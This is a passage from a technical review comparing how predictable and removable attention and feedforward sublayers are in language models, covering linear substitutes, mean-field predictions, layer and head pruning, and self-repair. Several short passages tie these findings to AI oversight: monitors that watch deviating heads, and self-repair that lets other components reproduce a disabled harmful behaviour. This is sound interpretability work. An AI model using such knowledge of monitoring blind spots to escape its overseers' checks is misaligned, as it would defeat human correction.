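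By the same arithmetic, GPT-2's published score of 0.84 could come from a map that predicts none of the variation in the outputs, if their constant part is about six times as long as the varying part. For GPT-2 Medium's 0.92, the constant part would have to be about twelve times as long. If the outputs instead averaged to zero, 0.84 would correspond to an R² of about 0.97. We can't tell where between these extremes either model lies without knowing the length of its average output.

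Constants of roughly this kind occur in GPT-2's residual stream. After the last layer, the average vector over common token types has length 379, while individual types are on average only 115 away from it. A predictor that always output that average would score about 0.7 on the uncentred formula.

### A centred version in larger models

In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) also predict attention outputs from the current position, but their linear map includes a constant term and they divide the squared error by the output's variance. On this measure, predicting only the average explains none of the variance. They use an upper bound on this error to estimate which attention sublayers are easiest to replace, then replace those with linear maps without retraining the model.

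The table gives Mistral-7B's average accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning tests. The intact model scores 70.2. For comparison, the table also includes an earlier method that removes attention sublayers and a version that replaces whole layers, including the feedforward block.

| Number replaced or removed | Attention, linear map | Attention, removed | Whole layer, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
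| 4 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 66.1 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 59.4 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 49.4 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 52.9 | not given |

Replacing eight of the model's 32 attention sublayers with linear maps lowers accuracy very little on these tests, but removing eight lowers it by less than a point, so this result says little about how well the maps predict attention outputs. The result for 16 sublayers is more informative. The maps recover about a third of the accuracy lost through removal, which means that the current position predicts some of the useful attention output but not most of it.

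The average also hides large differences between tests. With 16 linear maps, accuracy on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, falls from 83.8 to 76.7. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25, it falls from 65.3 to 33.0. MMLU is the only one of the eight tests that Erdogan and colleagues ran with worked examples in the prompt, so the model may have lost some of its ability to use those examples. But MMLU also requires more specialist knowledge than the others, so it's hard to be sure.

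### Heads that summarise the surrounding text

The attention sublayer may be doing something simple even when a prediction from the current position fails. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six heads in GPT-2's first layer that spread their attention widely. The hidden state there contains only the token and its position, so a predictor that uses only this state has to give the same answer for "the" at position 500 in every text.

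Gibson approximates each head's attention to an earlier token as a product of two terms, one for the token's position and one for its identity, divided by the sum of these products over all positions. This sum is fairly stable for a head that attends broadly and depends only weakly on content, so Gibson measures it once on a "calibration text" and treats it as a constant. This leaves a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens. Separating position from content typically moves only about 5 percent of a head's attention to different positions.

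This approximation makes it possible to find neurons in the first feedforward block that respond to the kind of text being processed. One of them separates Commonwealth from American English, because "favour", "centre" and "BBC" push its input one way, while "color", "Texas" and "program" push it the other way. These heads are close to linear once the predictor can read the surrounding words. The approximation is less reliable for unusual text such as computer code, where the sum it treats as constant changes for some heads.

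### Averages between token types

Adler and colleagues extend the idea of average attention to every head in a model. Their prediction for a single context looks up how much each token type usually attends to the others. A coarser version ignores the context and asks what a head adds, on average, to a token type such as "was" over a whole corpus. For each head they compute a kernel, a table whose entry P(s, t) is the average attention that tokens of type s give to tokens of type t, counting zero when t is absent. The predicted output for s is

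ẑ(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) · v(cₜ)

where cₜ is the average vector of type t at that layer, and v is the head's fixed value and output step.

The formula relies on two assumptions. The first is that how much a head attends to a token is unrelated to the value it copies from that token. Suppose the text around "bank" is about money half the time and about rivers the other half. When it is about money, the head gives "bank" a weight of 0.8 and copies a value of 1. When it is about rivers, the weight is 0.2 and the value is −1. The true average contribution is (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × −1) / 2 = 0.3. The formula multiplies the average weight, 0.5, by the average value, 0, and gets 0. The missing 0.3 is the covariance between attention and value.

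The second assumption is that applying v to an average vector gives about the same result as averaging v over all occurrences. This would hold exactly if v were linear, and only its layer normalisation is nonlinear. The measured difference in direction is tiny in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2.

Adler and colleagues then ran these predictions through a whole model without any text, which they call a rollout. A rollout starts with the input embedding of each of the 1,000 most common token types, which make up about two thirds of ordinary text. At each layer, it adds the predicted output of every head and runs the model's real feedforward block once on the result. They compared the rollout's predictions with the true average vector of each type, using cosine similarity after subtracting the overall mean. The table gives averages over layers.

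| Prediction | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean field | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Each token on its own | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| Word co-occurrence in place of attention | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| Kernel shuffled between token types | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245 |

The kernel contains information that the simpler substitutes lack, although Qwen's very low co-occurrence score is partly due to a numerical instability in its first layer. But much of the accuracy comes from the token alone. In GPT-2, running each token through the model without surrounding text scores 0.797, and the mean field closes about half of the remaining gap. Errors can also be large even when the cosine is high. In GPT-2, the mean field's typical error is 43 percent of a token type's typical distance from the overall mean, and in Qwen it is 64 percent.

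The rollout predicts average vectors, so it can succeed even if the heads do something very different in each context. Its success is therefore evidence about a model's average behaviour, but only weak evidence that a monitor could predict a particular output.

### The feedforward step causes most of the rollout's error

To find where the rollout goes wrong, Adler and colleagues started from the true averages at each layer and introduced the approximations one at a time. With exact attention, running the feedforward block once on the average input lowered the cosine by about 0.02 to 0.03 per layer. Applying the value step to averages and ignoring the covariance each lowered the cosine by at most about another 0.005.

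A perfectly linear block would cause no such error, because a linear map of an average equals the average of the mapped vectors. This error is therefore another measure of nonlinearity in feedforward blocks, and it ranks them differently from the linear fits. Whipp found that block 8 was the least linear in GPT-2, with an R² of 0.22, compared with 0.58 for block 4. Here, block 8's predicted average output has a cosine of 0.78 with the true average, while block 4's has a cosine of only 0.65.

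Attention and feedforward outputs were similarly predictable when Adler and colleagues scored each sublayer's own output. The average cosine was between 0.78 and 0.87 for attention in five models, and for feedforward blocks it was 0.77 in GPT-2 and 0.86 in Gemma-2. The feedforward error probably damages the rollout more because these blocks contribute more to the differences between token types, though the accounting doesn't test this directly.

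The feedforward step can fail badly, as it did in the two Llama models. Their attention predictions were as accurate as those for the other models, but the rollout's average cosine was only 0.72 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 for Llama-3.2-3B. In the smaller model, the second layer's feedforward block multiplied the incoming error by 17. About 25 of the block's 8,192 hidden units accounted for 95 percent of the nonlinear part of this increase, because the error was large enough to move them across the bend in their activation function. A substitute can therefore predict every attention sublayer accurately and still fail when a real feedforward block processes its output.

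### When the average stops being enough

The result reverses when the test is next-token prediction in real text. Adler and colleagues took 19 training checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and replaced every head's output with its mean-field prediction for the given context. They did this only for the 1,000 most common token types, which account for 65 percent of positions.

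For roughly the first 100 training steps, the swap changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), although the models had already improved by more than three nats. The swap had little effect because the heads were still close to their random starting state, not because attention had learned something simple. The models were improving through their embeddings, value matrices and feedforward blocks.

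Attention outputs start becoming harder to predict near step 128, and the difficulty climbs steeply from step 1,000 to step 2,000, when induction heads form. Because the increase starts earlier than that, induction heads can't be the whole explanation. It starts after the same number of tokens in all three models, even though the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. This suggests that the timing depends on the amount of training data, not on model size.

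After training on about 100 billion tokens, larger models lose more:

| Model | Increase in loss | Factor by which perplexity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.49 nats | 12 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.66 nats | 14 |
| Pythia-12B | 2.81 nats | 17 |

OLMo-2 has a different architecture and training corpus, so the result isn't specific to Pythia. With the mean field in place, all three models have similar losses, although the larger models predict text better when intact. Most of the benefit of scale therefore seems to come from computation that depends on context, which token averages can't replace.

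This appears to conflict with Shihab and colleagues' finding that attention became easier to predict as they trained a GPT-2 from scratch, with their score rising from 0.52 at 10,000 steps to 0.72 at 300,000. But their map takes the hidden state as input, which can contain more context as the model improves, while the mean field uses only averages between token types. An uncentred score could also rise because the constant part of the output grew. Both results can therefore be true, and the claim that attention becomes more predictable during training means little unless it specifies the predictor's inputs.

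In the two larger Pythia models, the average mean-field deviation peaks in mid-training and then declines, but the loss added by the substitution keeps rising. The remaining deviations therefore matter more to the models' predictions.

### The heads that deviate most

To find out which heads depend most on context, Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2. They averaged each head's output over many contexts for each token type, compared it with the average mean-field prediction, and subtracted the overall mean from both. The top 20 consist of:

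- five heads in the second and third layers that copy information about a token's absolute position;
- three induction heads;
- five "name movers", which Wang and colleagues had found to copy the right name when a sentence mentions two people;
- four heads that move other content, including one whose largest deviations all pointed to the document's topic;
- three heads that they could not explain.

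The lowest-ranked heads include several that attend to earlier copies of the current token and several that always attend one position back. Induction heads rank near the top, but each needs a head of the second kind in an earlier layer. Adler and colleagues suggest that averages describe the earlier head well because it applies the same rule at every position, while the induction head uses the result to look something up in a particular text. Overseers who watched only the heads that deviate most would see the lookup but miss the step that makes it possible.

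A head's rank also depends on how its deviation is averaged. The mean field spreads attention over all the tokens present and ignores their order, so in any single context it badly mispredicts a head that always looks one position back. Over many contexts, these errors cancel. On ordinary text, by contrast, induction heads' deviations in individual contexts are in the lowest third, because the text rarely repeats itself. When the text repeats, the deviations of four induction heads rise by 0.48 to 0.64, more than those of any other heads. Because of this sensitivity, mean-field deviation could serve as an alarm.

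A head that behaves predictably on ordinary text can still be important elsewhere. Adler and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, and selected the ten heads whose outputs differed most from their mean-field predictions. Adding those differences to a prompt with no examples made the model give the right antonym for 76 percent of new words. The same method almost never worked for capital cities. Four of the heads selected for at least one task were among the 15 that deviate least on ordinary text.

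### Unusual routing and unusual content

The table splits the deviation for four kinds of prompt into a routing part (where the head attends) and a content part (what it copies). It also shows the loss added by replacing attention with the mean field and by shuffling the prompt's tokens. Each row is an average over 48 to 60 prompts.

| Model and prompt | Deviation | Routing | Content | Loss added by mean field | Loss added by shuffling |
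|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, repeated random tokens | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 9.19 | 7.09 |
| GPT-2, examples of a task | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 9.90 | 5.86 |
| GPT-2, ordinary text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.36 | 2.53 |
| GPT-2, random tokens, no repeat | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.82 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2 2B, repeated random tokens | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 14.01 | 5.03 |
| Gemma-2 2B, examples of a task | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 18.02 | 6.33 |
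| Gemma-2 2B, ordinary text | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 2.36 | 2.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B, random tokens, no repeat | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

Routing is the larger part in every row, but a large routing part doesn't always mean that the model is learning from its context. Random tokens without a repeat have a fairly large routing part in both models because the corpus averages don't fit such strange text. The content part is lowest for these prompts, so it better separates strange input from useful context. GPT-2's total deviation doesn't separate ordinary text from random tokens at all.

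The deviation is better at distinguishing kinds of prompt than at distinguishing individual prompts within a kind. In GPT-2, the kind of prompt explains 69 percent of the variation in how much shuffling hurts, and including the deviation or either of its parts adds at most 0.4 percentage points.

The last two columns also suggest a simpler reason why the mean field fails on ordinary text, which is that it ignores word order. Replacing attention with the mean field there harms performance about as much as shuffling the words does. Some of the lost computation may be as simple as looking at the previous word, which a substitute that used position could reproduce. On repeated tokens and task examples, the mean field does considerably more harm than shuffling, so word order explains less of the failure there.

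### Replacing each sublayer in the same model

The most direct comparison of the two sublayers is in *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023), which fitted linear maps to the attention sublayers, feedforward blocks and layer normalisations of a 24-layer GPT-2. The researchers replaced one kind of component with its linear maps in every layer after a chosen one, then measured how often the model's top prediction matched the intact model's. Replacing attention changed the top prediction least often.

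This is surprising because attention is the only one of the three that combines information from different positions, and each linear map takes input from only one position. Yom Din and colleagues speculate that the model usually gathers most of the context it needs in the early layers, so later attention matters only in more delicate cases.

The design makes attention look easier to replace in at least two ways, though. They fitted and tested the maps on single Wikipedia sentences, at a random position in each, so there was often little context to lose. They also replaced components in many layers at once. When they replaced the feedforward blocks, the remaining attention sublayers received increasingly distorted inputs, and they suggest that this may "erode" attention after a few layers. This could not happen when they replaced attention, because no later attention remained. Part of the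 damage they measured for feedforward blocks may therefore be damage to attention.

Scores from separate studies are also hard to compare. In the same 124-million-parameter GPT-2, Whipp's linear maps for feedforward blocks have an average R² of 0.57, while Shihab and colleagues' maps for attention score 0.84. The higher score doesn't establish that attention is more linear, because on the centred scale it could correspond to almost any value between 0 and 0.97. The attention map also uses only one position as input, which can make attention look harder to predict than it is.

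Giving both substitutes their full inputs and using the same centred score would remove these two problems. A fair test would also replace one sublayer at a time and measure the change in loss, since a small prediction error can raise the loss more than a large one. The result would still depend on the text. In GPT-2, replacing attention with its mean field raises the loss by 2.36 nats on ordinary text but by 9.19 when the prompt repeats a random sequence, so a ranking based on ordinary text might not hold for prompts that require the model to use its context.

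## Removing attention layers, feedforward layers and single heads

Researchers can also delete a sublayer instead of fitting a substitute, letting the residual stream pass that point unchanged. They mostly do this to make models smaller or faster, and they usually judge the result by multiple-choice tests. Models can lose many attention layers with little effect on those tests, while losing feedforward blocks lowers scores much more. This result changes a lot with the task, so it isn't enough to show that feedforward blocks are the part worth watching.

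### Ranking sublayers by how little they change

The best-known comparison is by He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*. They ran 256 passages of web text through each model and compared the residual stream just before a sublayer, x, with the stream just after it, y:

importance = 1 − cos(x, y), where y = x + sublayer(x)

They averaged this over tokens, then deleted the lowest-scoring sublayers all at once, together with their layer normalisation and without any retraining.

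Suppose a sublayer's output is at right angles to the stream. If the output is 0.08 times as long as the stream, the cosine is 0.997 and the importance is 0.003. If it is 1.4 times as long, the cosine is 0.58 and the importance is 0.42. Real attention layers cover about this range. *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) measured the attention outputs in LLaMA-13B, which has 40 layers. The average output was about 1.4 times as long as the stream in the first layer, 0.3 times in layers 5 to 16, and 0.08 times in the last.

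The score can be low for a layer that rarely does anything but is important when it does. If a layer scores 0.4 on one token in a thousand and 0.003 on all the others, its average is 0.0034, so it would be among the first removed.

### The cost of removing eight layers

The table gives the average accuracy that He and colleagues measured on eight multiple-choice tests. Guessing would average 37.5.

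| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feedforward blocks | Without 8 whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 67.7 |

Eight layers are only a tenth of the 80 in Llama-2-70B. When He and colleagues removed more, accuracy was 73.8 without 32 of the attention layers and 55.7 without 32 of the feedforward blocks.

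Removing more attention layers does eventually hurt performance. With half of them removed, Llama-3-70B's average score on four tests falls from 75.1 to 73.3, but Llama-3-8B's falls from 67.6 to 55.4. More than half of the smaller model's loss comes from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where its score drops from 65.5 to 38.2. The larger model may lose less partly because it still has 40 attention layers, while the smaller one has only 16.

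The figure of 53.4 for Mistral-7B without eight feedforward blocks is probably too low. The scores behind it average 46.0 on four of the eight tests, but He and colleagues report 61.9 for the same removal on the same four tests in a separate check of their ranking method. The intact model averages 67.0 on them, so the loss is either 21 points or 5. They also measured a loss of 5 points in a later experiment with the instruction-tuned version, on a slightly different set of tests. If the smaller loss is right, feedforward blocks are still harder to remove than attention layers, but by a much smaller margin.

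Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) provide an independent check in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*. They removed one kind of sublayer from the last third of Llama-2-13B, without ranking the sublayers.

| Llama-2-13B | Average of four tests | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 58.5 | 82.1 | 55.4 | 36.9 |
| Last third without attention | 56.8 | 80.1 | 51.3 | 40.1 |
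| Last third without feedforward blocks | 48.2 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 40.7 |

The average result matches that of He and colleagues, but the results on some individual tests do not. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, accounts for much of the damage from removing feedforward blocks. On MMLU, removing attention does more harm, and the smaller Llama-2-7B shows the same reversal. The reversal disappears when Tyukin and colleagues keep the last layer intact, but most of their scores for removing feedforward blocks in that variant are identical to those for removing whole layers, which looks like a copying error.

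Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, went up after both removals. The damaged models may just have become worse at reproducing the falsehoods, since it seems unlikely that they had become more honest. This is a reason to be careful about using any one benchmark to measure damage.

Comparing equal numbers of layers also makes attention look easier to remove, because attention layers are smaller. In Mistral-7B, eight attention layers hold about 0.3 billion parameters and eight feedforward blocks about 1.4 billion. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) compared removals of equal size in Gemma-3-4B, using a different ranking. Cutting an eighth of the parameters through attention alone meant removing 23 of the 34 attention layers, and accuracy on eight tests fell from 64.8 to 33.1, which is close to guessing. Removing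 four whole layers cut the same number of parameters and left accuracy at 58.9.

### Why late attention layers change so little

The journal version of the layer-removal study, by He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, gives three reasons why attention layers change the stream so little:

- Many attention patterns are sparse, so a head draws on only a few positions.
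- The vectors at different positions have become similar ("over-smoothed"), so mixing them adds little that is new.
- Attention outputs are small compared with the stream.

By contrast, removing feedforward blocks badly impairs the model's ability to tell tokens apart.

Saikumar and Varghese theorize instead that late attention layers learn during training to suppress their own output. They identified removable layers from the weights alone, by multiplying each layer's query and key matrices together and measuring the size of the product. If the product is small, the layer can't distinguish strongly between positions, so its attention is nearly uniform. Removing up to 16 of LLaMA-13B's 40 attention layers chosen this way lowered its scores on seven tests by at most 1.5 percentage points.

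Suppression can't fully explain this redundancy, because He and colleagues also found it in randomly initialised models, which haven't learned anything. Geometry may explain part of it. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length is about a tenth as long as each of them, so a head that spreads its attention widely will tend to write a short vector. Training also matters. He and colleagues found in checkpoints of MAP-Neo-7B that feedforward blocks became more important during training, while the importance of attention layers changed much more slowly.

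The sublayers that models can spare are mainly late attention layers. With eight attention layers removed at random, Mistral-7B averaged 49.6 on four tests. It averaged 66.9 when the eight were chosen by cosine similarity, and the same when they were taken from the end of the model. With 12 layers removed, the average was 39.4 for random removal and 64.8 for the cosine ranking. The late layers may be dispensable only because earlier attention layers have already brought the relevant information to each position, as Yom Din and colleagues suggested for their linear substitutes.

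### Free generation

In a multiple-choice test, the researcher gives the model a question and compares the probabilities it assigns to a few listed options, so the model doesn't write anything. Users mostly want a model to write an answer, and removing parts of the model damages this ability much more than multiple-choice performance.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, tested both abilities in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

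| Test | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feedforward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice tests, average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Five generation tests, average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Removing eight attention layers slightly improves the model's performance on multiple choice but lowers its generation score by about two fifths. Removing eight feedforward blocks is still far more damaging, but the drop in generation undermines the claim that the attention layers were redundant.

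He and colleagues trace the difference to the last step of the model, where the softmax function turns a score for each token (its logit) into a probability. If removing a layer changes the logits by Δz, the distance between the old and new distributions is approximately

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var(Δz) / 2T²

where p and q are the old and new distributions, T is the sampling temperature, and the variance weights each token by its original probability. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, and changes to unlikely tokens hardly count. For example, suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and the removal raises one logit by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the variance is 0.04 and the divergence is about 0.02. The answer letters in a multiple-choice test were mostly among the unlikely tokens, where the shifts were mild, so their order often survived.

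Generation also feeds each token back into the model. If each token in a 200-token solution had a 1 percent chance of ruining it, only about 13 percent of solutions would be correct. With eight attention layers removed, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had an output distribution close to the intact model's at the first step, but the two diverged sharply at later steps. Given a simple word problem about selling clips, the altered model began with a plausible phrase and then produced a long string of digits.

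A model that fails to write an answer may still contain the information. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted half of the individual weights in Qwen3-8B, rather than whole layers, and asked it questions in nine languages. For 39 percent of the Swahili questions that the intact model had answered correctly both by picking an option and by writing the answer, the damaged model could still pick the right option but no longer wrote the answer. For English, the share was 12 percent.

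In these cases, the right answer had usually slipped only a few places in the model's ranking, and its first token had a median rank of 3.5. When the model always wrote its most likely token, accuracy over all languages fell from 46.9 to 37.8 percent. But the share of questions where at least one of ten random samples was correct fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 percent. Deleting parts of a model to make it forget something can therefore change its most likely answer while leaving the knowledge easy to recover.

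### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they have more opportunities to go wrong. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removed whole layers from Qwen3-8B, using the same kind of cosine score. MMLU accuracy declined gradually as more layers were removed. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, accuracy was near zero once a tenth of the layers were removed.

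They also varied the limit on the model's reasoning from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Longer reasoning improves the intact model's accuracy, and it mostly still helped after one layer was removed. With two or three layers removed, accuracy collapsed and longer reasoning no longer helped much. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions recovered some of the loss but left the model far below its original performance.

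A second model, s1.1-7B, often got stuck in loops after losing a single layer. On one problem, it correctly found that the relevant prime was 17, then repeated a statement about divisibility by 17 until it ran out of space. Wang and colleagues removed the attention and feedforward sublayers together, so this doesn't show which sublayer long reasoning depends on.

### Long prompts and retrieval heads

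Attention is the only sublayer that can bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt, so one would expect the damage from removing attention layers to show on long prompts. He et al. tested this with a long-input version of Llama-2-7B. The model had to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories, with one to five examples of each category in the prompt, which made the prompts about 2,000 to 14,000 tokens long.

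| Layers removed | Without attention layers | Without feedforward blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| 4 | 61.4 | 54.6 |
| 8 | 48.0 | 39.0 |

He and colleagues conclude that removing attention "maintains performance" on this task. That is true for two layers, but removing eight reduces accuracy by more than a quarter. On the multiple-choice tests, removing eight lowered the scores of other models of similar size by less than a point. Removing feedforward blocks again does more damage than removing attention. But the test had only 100 questions at each length, and general familiarity with the categories helps a model answer them, so the task doesn't measure only the ability to look something up.

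In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answered. As the model wrote its answer, they checked whether the token each head attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model was about to write. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copied in this way.

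Wu and colleagues found that fewer than 5 percent of heads in the models they tested were retrieval heads. When they disabled these heads, the models could no longer find the hidden sentence and often made up an answer. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Disabling the retrieval heads also damaged step-by-step reasoning, where a model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps, but had less effect on questions the model could answer from memory.

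This helps explain why attention looks so dispensable in multiple-choice averages. Many of those questions are short and test what the model learned in training, so a few heads can be essential to anything that depends on the prompt and still barely affect the average. This is a problem for oversight, because an AI agent's behaviour depends heavily on what it has just read.

### Text-embedding models

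Removing attention layers harms text-embedding models more than removing feedforward layers does. These models turn a text into one vector so that a search engine can match questions to documents. Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, used the cosine ranking to remove layers from E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B trained for search. They also removed layers from the ordinary Mistral-7B before training it for search. The table gives the average quality of the search results over 13 collections, on a scale from 0 to 100.

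| Model | Intact | 8 attention layers removed | 16 attention layers removed | 8 feedforward blocks removed | 16 feedforward blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral, no retraining | 59.1 | 54.3 | 2.7 | 57.2 | 24.7 |
| Mistral-7B, trained after removal | 56.1 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 55.3 |

Removing 16 attention layers from E5-Mistral makes its embeddings useless. Lei and colleagues argue that a language model can often predict the next token from nearby text, while an embedding has to capture the meaning of the whole passage. The two kinds of model share the same architecture, so a sublayer's importance depends on what the model was trained to do.

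This rule is weaker in the second row, where the model was trained after the removal. Removing 16 attention layers then lowered performance by only 2.4 points, compared with 0.8 for removing 16 feedforward blocks. The remaining layers evidently learned to do most of the gathering. A collapse after removal therefore shows that the trained model relied on those layers, but not that the task requires them.

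### Removing one head at a time

Before anyone removed whole attention layers, researchers had found that many single heads seemed unnecessary. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) removed each of the 96 encoder self-attention heads in a translation model, one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and half of those improved it. But removing many heads together caused noticeable damage once about 20 percent of the translation model's heads, or 40 percent of BERT's, were gone.

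Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further by training a translation model while gradually switching heads off. They removed 38 of its 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score out of 100. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the surviving heads had more time to adapt. The survey *Pre-Trained Models* (2021) lists similar findings of redundant heads in summarisation and language understanding.

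Removing one head at a time can be misleading. Suppose that without two particular heads, the right answer's logit is 1 point below a rival token's, and that each head adds 3 points to the right answer. The right answer then leads by 5 points with both heads and by 2 with only one. The model gets the answer wrong only when both heads are removed, so a researcher who tested each head separately would mark both as dispensable.

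In this example, the researcher could still notice that the lead had shrunk from 5 to 2. But if the second head adds its 3 points only when the first head hasn't, removing either head alone causes no drop. The lead is then 2 with one or both heads and −1 with neither.

### Self-repair

Real models behave a bit like the second version of this example. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name-mover heads they had discovered in GPT-2, "backup" heads in the same model started copying the name instead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with whole attention layers. After they removed an attention layer that was helping a model recall a fact, a later attention layer contributed more, and some late feedforward blocks that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off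 random units, so it had not simply learned to cope with missing parts.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families, but it was partial and varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Some of it comes from layer normalisation and needs no backup component. Removing a head can reduce the norm of the final residual stream, and layer normalisation then scales up what remains. This effect alone could make up for as much as 30 percent of a head's direct contribution.

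Self-repair complicates oversight. Removing a head may leave a behaviour unchanged even if that head normally produces it. And if someone disables a head that contributes to a harmful behaviour, other components may then produce much of the same behaviour.

### Heads that rest on the first token

Attention sinks offer another way to find dispensable heads. Sok and colleagues score each head by the average attention it gives to the first token. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing any one of the high-scoring heads had almost no effect on MMLU performance. Sok and colleagues describe these heads as "dumping grounds" for attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

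They then removed many such heads at once. The table gives results as percentages for a pruning ratio of 12.5 percent.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, intact | Qwen3-4B, pruned | Gemma-3-4B, intact | Gemma-3-4B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight multiple-choice tests, average | 64.9 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 31.7 | 39.2 | 26.3 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 75.0 | 54.3 | 34.8 | 34.1 |

Qwen3-4B loses almost nothing on multiple-choice questions but nearly two thirds of its score on school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B loses much less on mathematics, dropping from 49.1 to 44.5 on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

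Some of these heads may attend mostly to the first token and do something useful only when a particular pattern appears. Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their attention on MMLU questions, where such a pattern might never appear. This explanation would fit Adler and colleagues' finding that some heads that matter for learning from examples look entirely predictable on ordinary text. But the heads might also have been idle throughout, and removing them might have caused many small disturbances that added up over a long solution. Removing the same heads only at the steps where they attend to other tokens would help separate these explanations.

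### Sharing feedforward blocks

So far, feedforward blocks have mostly looked harder to do without. However, a model may need a feedforward block without needing a different one in every layer. Pires, Lopes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *One Wide Feedforward Is All You Need* by training translation models in which all encoder layers shared one feedforward block and the decoder layers had none. Translation quality fell only modestly. When they widened the shared block until the model had as many parameters as the original, it translated better and ran faster than the original.

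These models had adapted to the design from the start of training, but Verma, Murray and Duh (2025), in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, began with trained models. They first matched hidden units that behaved alike in different feedforward blocks, because the order of units within a block is arbitrary. They then averaged the blocks' weights and fine-tuned the result. This let them merge more than a third of the feedforward blocks in models for language, translation and images while keeping performance close to the original.

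A layer with a shared or merged block still applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so these results don't show that a linear map can easily approximate the computation. Only the decoder layers in the translation models had no feedforward blocks, and they were trained that way from the start. The results do suggest that neighbouring blocks partly duplicate one another. The removal experiments could not reveal this because deleting several blocks removes every copy of what they share, as in the example with two heads.

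### Dispensable and predictable are different properties

Deleting an output also removes any constant part that later layers rely on. Suppose a head writes the same vector at every position. The vector carries no information about the text, and a substitute could predict it perfectly. But if later layers rely on that vector, deleting the head may severely damage the model's performance. Replacing the head's output with its average, which researchers call mean ablation, would do no damage. Sok and colleagues set the outputs of their chosen heads to zero without adding back their averages, so some of the damage they measured could come from missing constants.

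A layer's output may also be impossible to predict and still be dispensable, because later layers don't use it or the test doesn't require it. Combining the two measurements shows how much of the damage a simple substitute would prevent. When Erdogan and colleagues did this for 16 attention layers of Mistral-7B, linear maps recovered about a third of the accuracy lost through removal. A ranking based on removal alone would treat all of that loss as equally hard to replace.

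The choice of test can change which layers look redundant. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* compares two objectives for choosing which whole layers to remove, across three model families and seven search methods. The two objectives lead to qualitatively different choices, and the paper suggests there may be no universal ranking of layers. *ElastiFormer* (2024) reports a smaller example in Gemma-2-2b-it, where the damage from removing heads and feedforward blocks follows a different pattern for mathematics than for code.

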